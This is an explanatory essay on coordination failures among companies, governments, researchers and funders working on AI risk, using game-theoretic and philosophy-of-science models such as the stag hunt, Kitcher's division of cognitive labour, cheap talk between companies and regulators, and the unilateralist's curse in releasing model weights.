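# Coordination Failures Among People and Institutions Working on AI Risk

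## What counts as a coordination failure in work on AI risk

Work on AI risk aims to foresee and reduce the harm that artificial intelligence could do, from unfair decisions about individuals to accidents, deliberate misuse and a loss of human control over very capable systems. No single authority directs it. Companies, governments, researchers and charities each do part of the work, with their own vocabularies and rules, and many of them complain that their work is poorly coordinated. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, wants better coordination across the whole field. Others speak of a coordination crisis that itself makes catastrophe more likely. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about the field and partly on what counts as a coordination failure.

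### The actors and what they control

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable models and decide how to test them, when to release them and what to publish about them. Several have adopted a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about those risks. Outsiders see little beyond what the companies choose to show. Private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures, according to the British foreign policy institute Chatham House (2026).

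Governments have both institutes and regulators. The UK AI Security Institute tests models and studies risks, largely by agreement with the companies, and cannot stop a release. Regulators have legal powers. The European Commission's AI Office, for instance, supervises makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission can fine those that break the rules.

International bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the Council of Europe control agendas and drafts. They convene governments, publish principles and sponsor treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them.

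Most of the ideas in work on AI risk come from two research traditions. The AI safety community focuses on controlling advanced systems and on catastrophic risk, while the AI ethics community focuses on fairness, accountability and present harms. Members of each community publish mostly within their own tradition, and they determine which questions seem worth asking and which terms students learn.

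Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and check companies' claims. They choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions, but they depend on the companies for any deep access to a model.

Funders decide which researchers and evaluators outside companies and governments have the money to continue their work. A few philanthropies, such as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), have a lot of influence.

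Campaign groups control neither models nor laws. PauseAI, which wants to halt training of the most powerful AI systems, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which fights biased AI, compete for the attention of voters and legislators.

### The terms

A coordination failure is an outcome that everyone involved, judging by their own aims, likes less than another they could have reached by acting together. Economists use a stricter definition, in which the worse outcome must also be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own action. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, asked why an economy can settle at low output when everyone would be better off with more. In their model, each player chooses a level of effort, and a player who chooses $e_i$ while all the others choose $e$ receives $V(e_i, e)$. Spillovers are positive if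 the others' effort benefits the player ($V_2 > 0$, the derivative with respect to the others' effort). Efforts are strategic complements if the others' effort also makes the player's own effort more worthwhile ($V_{12} > 0$). With enough complementarity the game can have several equilibria, and with positive spillovers everyone prefers the one with the highest effort. Players at a lower equilibrium are in a coordination failure.

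Cooper and John use an extreme case from the economist John Bryant, in which output per person depends on whoever works least. Any level of effort that everyone shares, up to the best one, is then stable, because nobody gains by working harder than the rest. A shared format for reporting safety tests is somewhat similar, because it is worth little to a company that adopts it alone but much more once the others have adopted it.

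The broader definition also includes the prisoner's dilemma, where all parties prefer joint restraint to no restraint, but each does better still by defecting while the others hold back. The distinction affects which remedies work. A group at the worse of two equilibria may need only a trusted announcement, since nobody has a reason to leave the better one once there. A group in a prisoner's dilemma needs some way to detect and punish defection, however well its members understand one another.

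Coordination does not require agreement, or even contact. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, a study of how states cooperate, separates harmony, where each party's own policies happen to serve the others, from cooperation, where the parties adjust to one another. If their policies conflict and nobody tries to adjust, the result is discord. A government can adjust without saying so, by changing a policy to spare another trouble. Coordination can also be bad for everybody else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. It also describes collusion, which is unwelcome cooperation. The paper is about AI agents, but the distinctions also apply to people. If the AI companies agreed to keep their safety pledges too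 loose to enforce, their successful coordination would leave the public worse off.

Fragmentation is the division of work on AI risk among groups and institutions with separate terms, methods, rules or channels. It may or may not be a coordination failure. The term has a longer history in environmental politics. In *The Institutional Fragmentation of Global Environmental Governance*, Zelli and van Asselt (2013) use it for the growing diversity of norms, treaties and organisations on a single issue, and for the challenges to coordination among them. Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues, using climate governance as their example, classify fragmentation by degree as synergistic, cooperative or conflictive. They argue that moderate fragmentation can bring significant benefits as well as costs, and that high fragmentation probably makes the overall governance arrangement perform worse.

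Duplicated work repeats what others have done or are doing. It is wasteful only when it provides no check on the other work, no competition and no new result.

Strategic ambiguity is wording that a speaker deliberately keeps vague because vagueness is useful. Eisenberg argued in 1984 that it helps people with different goals work together and makes organisations easier to change, but also protects those who already hold privileged positions. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast researchers who treat ambiguity as an obstacle to collective action with others who think it can be a resource. A vague safety pledge may hold a coalition together or may be a way of promising nothing, and a reader can't tell which from the wording alone.

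### A test for a claimed failure

Anyone who claims that a coordination failure occurred needs to show that the parties could have reached an alternative they would all have preferred, given their own aims. The comparison should include the effort of coordinating. If two teams would have used more resources on meetings than they lost by overlapping, the overlap was not a mistake. What the parties could have reached also depends on what they knew at the time, what the law allowed, and whether they could trust each other to keep an agreement.

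Suppose two teams each spend a year building a test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and nobody can compare their scores afterwards. If both teams wanted comparable scores, cared little whose design they used and could have agreed on one in an afternoon call, they failed to coordinate. But if one team works for a regulator that prefers false alarms to misses, the other works for a company anxious to ship, and no compromise suits both, they have a conflict of aims. Or the teams may have known about each other and kept their designs separate so that each test could reveal the other's blind spots, in which case the repetition is useful diversity. An outsider who counted the tests and compared their definitions couldn't tell these three cases apart.

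Whether the lack of a global AI regime counts as a coordination failure depends partly on what the United States and China want. Chatham House describes a deadlock in which the US, home to many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to constrain its industry. If that is accurate, the US does not prefer a global regime to the current situation, and the lack of one reflects a conflict of aims, however dangerous the result. If instead both governments would accept mutual limits, and inspectors could verify them, the lack of a deal would be a coordination failure. Chatham House expects that durable governance may emerge only in a crisis, once inaction is plainly worse than coordination. Because this forecast is that incentives will change, it lends little support to the idea that the two governments have merely misunderstood each other.

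Some people in AI safety also argue that diversity can be useful. In *Path to Victory*, Leong (2026) reflects on a fellowship programme in Sydney and argues that consensus on the exact bounds of the problem would probably do net harm, because it would make it much easier to neglect some value or threat completely and regret it later.

### The diagnosis of a coordination crisis

Meyer's (2025) master's thesis in philosophy and economics, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, makes the opposite case. Meyer argues that billions flow into AI safety research while the technical, policy and strategy communities work with incompatible frameworks. (The thesis also presents software that turns written arguments about AI risk into probability models.) In the introductory chapter, *The Coordination Crisis in AI Governance*, he attributes three harms to this incompatibility.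 First, safety gaps open between communities, because policymakers' decisions may invalidate the assumptions under which technical researchers solved a problem. Second, resources are misallocated, with several teams developing similar frameworks while unglamorous areas stay understaffed. Third, interventions work against each other, as when a safety standard that favours established companies speeds up riskier development elsewhere.

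Of these, the safety gap is the most promising candidate for a coordination failure. An engineer who designs a safeguard and an official who drafts a rule would normally both want the safeguard to work under the rule, and they could talk to each other. But the chapter gives no case in which this went wrong. Meyer describes the clashing interventions as possibilities, using "may" and "might", and his historical precedent, the nuclear arms race, was a contest between rival states. A shared vocabulary would not have removed the rivalry. He also likens AI development to "a multi-player prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt", but better shared understanding could be enough only in the stag hunt, where the hunters must all take part to catch the stag and each will gladly take part if sure of the others.

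Meyer and Coleman Snell make the same diagnosis in *The Missing Piece*, a post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. They compare AI governance to a distributed computer system with no operating system, in which each organisation runs its own program and nothing allocates resources or passes information to those who need it. They propose a grand strategy, which they define as a set of strategies for many agents that specifies what each should do in every scenario it may meet. They want people to work it out in public discussion, with the help of computational tools.

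The argument for such a demanding remedy rests on several claims. Tacit coordination can emerge when goals are simple and feedback is clear, but AI development has neither. Mistakes may be irreversible, so nobody can count on learning from them. Assessing the risks takes knowledge from more than one discipline. Without an agreed ranking of problems, people settle for measures that nobody objects to, such as ethics principles that gain consensus by being abstract and non-binding.

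This argument is somewhat persuasive, especially the point about feedback. But the post's leading example of fragmentation is that specialists disagree about whether to speed up AI development or slow it down. If some want it faster and others want it slower, there is no joint plan that both groups would prefer to their own, at least until someone changes their mind about the facts or the values. The successes the post cites, such as the eradication of smallpox, had goals that hardly anyone opposed. A grand strategy looks more feasible for a coalition that already shares an aim, and the post does primarily address AI governance researchers, effective altruists and their allies.

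### The table of duplicated efforts

The most concrete evidence that Meyer offers for misallocation is a table of three pairs of research programmes:

| Research area | The pair | Duplication | What the field supposedly loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Anthropic's mechanistic interpretability; DeepMind's concept activation vectors | Medium | Attention to multi-agent safety |
| Alignment frameworks | MIRI's embedded agency; FHI's comprehensive AI services | High | Work on institutional design |
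| Risk assessment | GovAI's policy models; CSER's existential risk frameworks | High | Capability benchmarks |

Meyer does not say how he measured duplication or what separates "medium" from "high", so the ratings are his impressions. The works underlying the first two rows do not support their ratings.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which start from an idea that a person already has. To find out whether stripes affect how a network recognises zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart by the network's internal activity. This gives a direction that represents "striped". The researcher then reports the share of zebra pictures for which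 a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra".

Mechanistic interpretability of the kind the table credits to Anthropic mostly works in the opposite direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls it reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. Sharkey and colleagues recommend this method because a network may rely on concepts no human would think to look for. The two methods share a broad purpose, so some overlap is likely, but they answer different questions. The review also has authors from both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Martin Wattenberg helped to write both papers, so researchers on the two sides of this row of the table were evidently in touch.

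The works in the second pair differ more. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys the obstacles to a formal theory of good reasoning for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Drexler (2019) doubts that the subject should centre on such agents. He expects advanced AI to arrive as a wide range of services, with agents as one class of product among others. If a funder had closed either programme as redundant, one side would have lost its advocates in a live dispute over whether to repair the theory of the agent or start from something else. Both works were six years old when Meyer submitted his thesis, and FHI had closed the year before.

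The table lists no publications for the third pair, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), so readers have nothing to check.

The last column raises a separate problem, because merging two overlapping teams would not necessarily have helped the neglected topic. Hammond and colleagues agree with Meyer that researchers have neglected multi-agent risks, but they explain the neglect by saying that systems of many interacting agents were still rare and that single agents already posed plenty of unsolved problems. They do not cite duplicated interpretability research as a cause.

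None of this shows that waste is rare in the field. Meyer grants that some duplication improves reliability, as replication does in science, but how much of the existing overlap makes results more reliable is an open question. Answering it would require finding teams that repeated work which others had finished and would have shared, and then checking whether anyone learned anything from the second result.

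In his concluding chapter, *Toward Coordinated AI Governance*, Meyer writes that he began by believing that the crisis came mainly from experts talking past each other and that translation tools would bring about coordination. He came to accept that deep disagreements about values, priorities and acceptable risks would remain "even with perfect communication". He also leaves measuring any improvement in coordination to future research. The dispute is therefore over how much of the field's division comes from misunderstanding or lack of contact, which better tools might reduce, and how much comes from people who understand each other and want different things.

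### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorist can use a formal model to prove that people who share an aim may still reach an outcome none of them wants, but not that this has happened in AI. Publication records show who works with whom, but not whether either side would gain from more contact. Comparing company policies or laws shows where the wording differs, though seldom why. Keohane warned against classifying a single act as cooperative or discordant without considering the expectations around it, and the warning also applies to counting citations and clauses. Surveys provide more direct evidence of people's aims, at least as people report them. A case report can establish that a better option was available at the time, which is the hardest part of the test to meet, but people tend to write up the memorable cases. Researchers can use an experiment to measure whether a shared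 tool changes what participants believe or how well they understand each other, but it is harder to observe whether institutions then act differently.

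## Models of why actors with a common aim duplicate work, keep separate frameworks and stay vague

Well-informed people who choose sensibly and want much the same result can still adopt incompatible frameworks, duplicate research and make vague promises. Game theorists, philosophers of science and organisation theorists have built models of how this happens. The models are simple, and most predate the present AI industry, but they help to show which remedies could work in which situations.

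### Separate frameworks

Suppose two organisations that test AI models each grade risks by their own framework. A shared framework would serve both better, because each could use the other's results. An organisation that switches alone, however, loses the link to its old records and gains nobody to compare results with. The payoffs to one organisation might be:

| | The other adopts the shared framework | The other keeps its own |
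|---|---|---|
| Adopt the shared framework | 4 | 0 |
| Keep its own | 3 | 3 |

*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) analyzes a game based on a story from Rousseau. Hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but one who doubts the others can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both equilibria, and everyone prefers hunting stag together.

If an organisation thinks the other will adopt the shared framework with probability $p$, it expects $4p$ from adopting it too and 3 from keeping its own. It therefore does better by adopting only if $p$ is above 0.75. An organisation that thinks the chance is one half will keep its own framework even though it would prefer that both switched, so its refusal does not show that it dislikes the shared one.

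Larger groups need more trust. If the shared framework is useful only when five others all adopt it, and each decides independently with probability $q$, then $q^5$ must reach 0.75, so $q$ must be at least about 94%. With twenty others, the figure is nearly 99%. Skyrms credits Hume with the same point, that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people can hardly do so.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions that everyone must adopt and that everyone decides separately. If the framework is worth adopting once four of the five others use it, each needs to be only about 81% likely to adopt. If a single event, such as a large funder making adoption a condition of its grants, would decide whether all five adopt, the threshold returns to 75%. A standard that is useful to its first few adopters therefore has much better prospects than one that needs the whole field.

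Skyrms is pessimistic about a group's chances of moving from the worse equilibrium, where everyone hunts hare, to the better one, where everyone hunts stag. When people meet at random and gradually adopt whichever strategy is more successful, the share of stag hunters shrinks whenever it is below three quarters. Occasional random experiments do not help much, because the population still spends almost all its time hunting hare. A central figure who interacts with everyone and seldom changes strategy can help, because if that person switches to stag, the rest will probably follow within two rounds. However, a switch back to hare spreads just as fast.

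Letting people choose their partners helps more. In a model by Skyrms and Robin Pemantle, stag hunters learn to work with each other and prosper, and the hare hunters gradually imitate them. But if people respond only to their last partner instead of copying whoever does best, the group splits into two permanent classes that never interact. A coalition that shares a framework could therefore win over the rest of a field or become one more separate camp.

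The analysis so far assumes that nobody wants to hunt hare while the others hunt stag. That assumption can fail if the shared framework is strict and a company that ignores it can release its models sooner than a rival that follows it. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both comply and 2 if neither does, while a company that defects alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 1. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by defecting whatever its rival does, so it would defect even if it were certain that the rival would comply.

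*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that AI development has this second structure. It gives computer-checked proofs that such payoffs make universal defection the only equilibrium of a single round, although everyone would prefer universal restraint. But the proofs assume these payoffs, and whether AI companies face them is an empirical question. As Dasdan notes, the political scientist Robert Jervis also analysed rivalry between states as a stag hunt, in which a state prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the others. Dasdan also cites a review of experiments in which Robyn Dawes concluded that people cooperate more in such dilemmas when they have reason to think others will. Assurance that others will cooperate may therefore increase cooperation more in practice than the model allows.

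Repeated dealings can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms supposes that after each round there is a 0.6 chance of another. Two companies that each cooperate until the other defects, and defect from then on, can each expect a total payoff of $3/(1-0.6) = 7.5$. A company that always defects against such a partner gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 7, so cooperating is the better reply. But two companies that always defect can expect 5 each, and a conditional cooperator that meets one can expect only 4, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Cooperating is the better choice only for a company that thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Cooperation also requires that the companies can see each other's defections and, with these payoffs, that the chance of another round is at least one half. A company that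 expects one decisive breakthrough to settle the contest has little reason to care about later rounds.

Game theorists call a middle case the battle of the sexes. Two evaluators both want a common standard, but each wants it to be its own. Suppose the evaluator whose framework is adopted gets 4 and the other gets 3, both get 2 if they keep separate frameworks, and both get 0 if each switches to the other's. Both would do better with either common standard than with separate ones, but each is tempted to hold out in case the other gives way. In the equilibrium where neither can predict the other, each holds out with probability 0.8, and they stay apart 64% of the time. Each then expects 2.4, less than the 3 it could have had by conceding at the start. A coin toss, a neutral design or a bargain in which each gives way on a different standard would solve this problem. Trust would not, because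 neither doubts that the other wants a common standard.

To help tell these cases apart, one can ask what an organisation would do if it were sure that all the others were about to adopt a given framework. It would adopt the framework too in a stag hunt or a battle of the sexes, though in the battle of the sexes it would first try hard to influence which framework the others chose. In a prisoner's dilemma it would refuse. An organisation might also refuse because it thinks the shared framework is worse than its own, perhaps because the shared one leaves out a hazard. In that case the payoff of 4 was wrong, and keeping separate frameworks is not a coordination failure.

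### Duplicated work

Researchers trying to solve the same problem may all crowd onto one approach. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can either use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better odds, so everyone uses it, and nobody is working on the alternative if crystallography fails. Each chemist's choice is reasonable, but a planner would assign some of them to the less promising method, because each extra worker adds less to a method that already has plenty.

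Kitcher then imagines a second community, whose members mainly want the prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone working on it has an equal chance of the prize. A crowded method becomes unattractive, and some researchers move to the neglected one for selfish reasons. In one version of the model, $n$ workers give method $i$ a chance of success of

$$p_i(n) = p_i(1 - e^{-kn}),$$

where $p_i$ is the best chance the method could ever have and $k$ measures how quickly extra workers help. Take twelve researchers, $k = 1$, and methods whose best chances are 0.6 and 0.3. If all twelve choose the better method, the community succeeds with probability 0.60. The prize-seekers divide eight to four. On Kitcher's simplifying assumption that the two methods never both succeed, their community succeeds with probability 0.894, and the best possible division, six to six, reaches only 0.898.

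Competition for credit can spread researchers out very well, but it can also fail to. Suppose three teams are looking for a way to detect deception by AI models. Method A has a 0.60 probability of success if one team works on it, 0.66 if two do and 0.69 if three do. Method B has a 0.22 probability of success if one team works on it. Teams on a successful method share its credit equally.

With all three teams on A, each expects $0.69/3 = 0.23$ of the credit. A team that moved to B would expect 0.22, so it stays. Yet if the two methods succeed or fail independently, its move would raise the chance that at least one works from 0.69 to

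$$1 - (0.34 \times 0.78) \approx 0.73.$$

The third team adds only 0.03 to A's chances but receives 0.23 in expected credit, most of which the other two would have earned without it. With these numbers, self-interest keeps the team on A when it would be more useful on B whenever B's chance of success is between about 0.09 and 0.23. Above that range the team switches to B on its own, and below it the team is more useful on A.

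Whether this counts as a coordination failure depends on what the teams want. If they care mostly about solving the problem, all three prefer to spread out, and they need only tell each other their plans. If they care only about credit, the team that moves loses 0.01 while each of the others gains 0.10. The moving team would then agree only if the others compensated it, for instance with a share of the credit for A. A funder could also make the move worthwhile by offering a slightly larger grant for B.

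The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. If the two methods never both succeed, as Kitcher assumes, spreading out would give a total chance of 0.88, and crowding would look much worse. If both methods tend to fail for the same reasons, spreading out gains less than in the independent case. Credit rules can also be harsher than in the example. If only the first to succeed gets credit when both methods work, a lone team on B with an even chance of being first expects only about 0.15, so a team is even less likely to move there.

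Kitcher also found that large communities can keep neglecting a method that needs a critical mass of workers, because one researcher who switches to it contributes too little to make it worthwhile. His remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. In AI safety, a funder could do the same by backing several teams on a neglected approach together, which might achieve more than offering the same grants one by one.

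The models also assume that researchers know where everyone else is working and roughly how good each method is. Companies keep some of their research private, so two AI safety teams may overlap because neither knows about the other. A public register of projects would help with that kind of duplication, but not with the duplication in the example, where the three teams already know what the others are doing.

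### When repetition is useful

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, extended Kitcher's idea. Science gives nearly all the reward for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens explains this priority rule as a way to divide effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible.

Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that the defence assumes published findings can be replicated. If many cannot, society needs people to check them, but the priority rule discourages checking because the second team gets little or nothing. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated a population of competing scientists whose research habits evolve according to what earns rewards. Rewarding priority led to smaller samples and less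 reliable results. Increasing the reward for second results reduced the damage.

The same incentives can therefore produce too much duplication before a result is published and too little afterwards. Several teams race to publish one attractive result, and once it is out nobody wants to repeat it. A count of overlapping projects would make such a field look wasteful, even though it might badly need more replication.

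Repeating a study is more useful when the repeat can go wrong in different ways from the original. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in five. A second test with independent errors reduces the chance that both clear it to one in twenty-five, but a second test with all the same flaws leaves the chance at one in five. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* argues that society generally does well to keep several projects going on any problem worth pursuing, because nobody knows which will succeed. But it adds that scientists of similar ability are likely to succeed at the same thing when their projects have highly correlated risks.

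A more surprising argument for division is that sharing results can lead a whole group to give up on the better option. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each tests the treatment they think is better, so the last two test the new one, and by bad luck both get results that count slightly against it. When all four share their results, their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it again, and the error is permanent. In Zollman's example this happens with probability 0.16. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56 and she would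 have kept testing the new treatment.

Zollman simulated larger groups and varied which members could see each other's results. Groups where everyone saw all the results agreed fastest, but they were more likely to agree on the wrong answer. In sparse networks, only a few members see any given run of unlucky results, and somebody usually keeps testing the better option long enough to discover the mistake. Good results also spread slowly, so these networks are more reliable but take longer to agree.

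*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests the model with a wider range of numbers and finds that sparse networks have an advantage only when the truth is hard to discover. Zollman had compared an option that succeeds 50% of the time with one that succeeds 50.1% of the time. In groups of ten who ran 1,000 trials each per round, the sparse network's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from a sparse network. With 100 members and Zollman's original odds, the sparse group was always right but took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 rounds for the fully connected group, which was right 99.12% of the time.

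Some questions about AI risk probably fall in the difficult range, since few people study them and the evidence is thin. But a field that may need answers before the next generation of models can't wait a hundred times as long for them. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better ways to avoid settling too early, such as having some researchers continue to explore unpopular options and requiring stronger evidence before anyone drops a theory. Both let everyone see all the data. They also point to a related model in which some participants only want to sway the community to their view. Better-connected networks do better in that model, which matters for AI risk because companies study the safety of their own products. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* notes that the mechanisms that preserve diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on theories that work.

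Zollman's result only weakly supports the kind of fragmentation people complain about in AI risk. The researchers in his model hear from a limited number of colleagues, but they understand every result they receive, and he recommends limiting information only as long as the network stays connected. Two communities that cannot understand each other's findings have the delay in spreading results, but not the eventual correction of errors. The result better supports letting several teams work on a question for a while before they compare notes.

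### Vague commitments

Eisenberg uses the term "unified diversity" for the way vagueness holds a coalition together. He argues that clarity is a poor measure of whether communication in an organisation is effective, because people in organisations have several goals that often conflict. He gives no formal model.

Suppose an AI company wants to publish a safety commitment, and its strictness can be rated from 0 to 10. The company's safety staff will support nothing below 7, and regulators will hold off on new rules only if it is 6 or higher. Investors will accept at most 4, and the rivals that the company hopes will make the same commitment will match nothing above 5. No precise commitment can satisfy all four groups, but a promise to release models only after "adequately" reducing their risks might, because each group can interpret "adequately" in its own way.

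The vague promise may be useful because it can allow the company to hire testers and start collecting evidence while the argument about strictness continues. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change*, a case study of New Zealand's major science-funding agency, argues that communication staff can use ambiguity to manage competing demands and to encourage varied and creative responses from the people the agency deals with. A public body with many constituencies may have few alternatives to ambiguity.

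The wording causes difficulty when somebody has to apply it. Suppose the test results for a new model would require a delay under a commitment of strictness 7 but not under one of strictness 4. The company must then disappoint either its staff or its investors. Whoever has the authority to interpret the vague wording makes the decision, which is one way that ambiguity protects those already in charge. The Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication* summarises Annette Markham's 1996 case study of employees' experience of ambiguity at a small design company. The summary notes that employees may be unable to express their opinions freely when power is unequal, although earlier studies had suggested that leaders could use ambiguity to encourage several viewpoints. Safety staff therefore take a risk if they accept a vague commitment without having some say over its interpretation.

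Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, examine a different source of vagueness. They ask how much an informed party can credibly tell someone whose interests differ from its own, if talk costs nothing and nobody can check it. In the simplest version, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, works through, a sender knows a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A receiver hears the sender's message and chooses an action $a$. The receiver wants $a$ to equal $\theta$, while the sender wants it to equal $\theta + b$. Their payoffs are

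$$u_R = -(\theta - a)^2, \qquad u_S = -(\theta + b - a)^2.$$

For an AI company and a regulator, $\theta$ could be how safe a new model is, and $a$ could be how much freedom the regulator allows. The bias $b$ is the extra freedom the company would like. If $b$ were 0.1 and the regulator believed exact reports, a company whose model had a safety of 0.5 would report 0.6. The regulator would expect this and discount the report, so exact reports cannot be credible.

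Two broad messages can be credible. If the company says only whether safety is below or above 0.3, the regulator responds to "below" with 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company at 0.2 wants 0.3. It gets 0.15 if it tells the truth and 0.65 if it lies, and 0.65 is much further from 0.3, so it tells the truth. The boundary lies at 0.3 because a company there wants 0.4, which is equally far from the two responses.

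In general each range must be $4b$ wider than the one below it. To fit $N$ ranges between 0 and 1, $2N(N-1)b$ must be less than 1, which gives the following limits:

| Bias $b$ | Most messages that can be credible |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

As interests diverge, messages get coarser until they carry no information. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in Crawford and Sobel's original proof and confirmed the theorem.) The range of possibilities each message covers also widens towards the top of the scale. When a company admits its model is unsafe, the regulator can infer fairly precisely how unsafe it is, but a reassurance covers a wide range of possible models, so the regulator learns much less from it.

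The company loses from this too. With $b = 0.1$, its expected loss is about 0.041 under the two broad messages but would be 0.010 if the regulator always learned the truth. A company that does not yet know how safe its next model will be should therefore welcome a way to make its later reports verifiable, such as an outside audit. Once it knows that the model is bad, it may well prefer to avoid an audit, so the time to agree on one is before the results come in.

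Wolitzky points out that every game of this kind also has an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores all messages, so the sender has no reason to make them informative. If regulators treat safety statements as public relations, a company gains nothing by writing a more careful one, even when both sides would do better with informative statements. This is a coordination failure in the strict economic sense, because neither side can escape it by changing only its own behaviour.

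The basic model has one sender, one receiver and a single number to report. Senders can be more honest when there are several things to report or several senders. A seller who wants to sell either of two goods can credibly say which is better, because the seller has no reason to favour one over the other. In Wolitzky's example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and also helps the buyer. A company might likewise be credible about which of two hazards worries it more, even if it would not be credible about how dangerous either is. However, Wolitzky doubts that this result survives small changes in the seller's preferences. A receiver can also learn more from several senders who know the same facts, by punishing them when their reports disagree. This would help a regulator who asks several companies about a shared hazard, but it would help much less with facts that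 only one company knows.

The two theories explain different parts of the company's commitment. Only the company knows how much delay it would really accept for the sake of safety. It can probably be more candid about this with staff who want roughly what it wants than with regulators whose interests differ more. But a published commitment reaches every audience at once. A figure precise enough to satisfy staff would alarm investors, and regulators might not believe it anyway. A company that hopes its rivals will hold back also has a reason to overstate its own restraint.

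A company might also write "adequately" in a commitment simply because nobody yet knows how to measure the danger. Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023), in *Ambiguity in Organization Theory*, distinguish uncertainty, which more facts can reduce, from ambiguity, where the meaning itself is unclear or people interpret it in conflicting ways. If the company is vague because of uncertainty, its wording should become more precise as the science improves. If the wording stays vague after good measurements exist, the more likely explanation is a coalition that cannot agree or a conflict of interest with the audience. If the company becomes more precise only after auditors gain access to its models, its earlier vagueness probably had more to do with credibility than with ignorance.

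## Models of how uncoordinated action can raise the risk

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), claims that coordination failures are "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. Duplicated tests and vague promises waste effort, but they don't necessarily make an AI disaster more likely. For the chapter's claim to be true, the lack of coordination must itself add danger, and theorists have described several ways this could happen.

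### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several developers each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Each must decide whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run it. Publication would in fact do more harm than good. All the developers want what is best for the world, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is best. If $n$ developers judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

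$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n,$$

which is 5% for one developer, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Nobody has become more reckless as the group has grown. There are simply more people who could make the mistake.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this tendency the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and an agent acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts 16% of the time, and at least one of four does so about 50% of the time. Whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic agent, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high even when the average is accurate. The curse can therefore occur even when every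 agent is unselfish and unbiased.

Uncoordinated action carries more risk when the action is irreversible. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw all the copies or make sure they all receive safety updates.

The figures of 40% and 64% assume that the developers judge independently. If all the developers relied on the same study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication would stay at 5% however many there were. A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose a shared study misleads everyone 4% of the time, and otherwise each developer errs alone about 1% of the time, so each is still wrong 5% of the time. The chance of publication is then about 14% with ten developers and 22% with twenty.

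Shared errors also make voting a less effective remedy. A majority of ten independent developers would approve the harmful release about three times in a million, but about 4% of the time with the shared study. When everyone in a field reads the same reports, the curse is less of a risk, but they are more likely to all make the same mistake.

The same arithmetic applies when any one party can block a good action. If a treaty needs ten signatures and each government has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the treaty fails 40% of the time. Giving every developer a veto over every release would therefore make harmful releases less likely but block more good ones. Requiring approval from any two of the ten developers does better in this example. The chance of the harmful release falls from 40% to about 9%, and a good release that each developer recognises as good 95% of the time would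 almost always go ahead.

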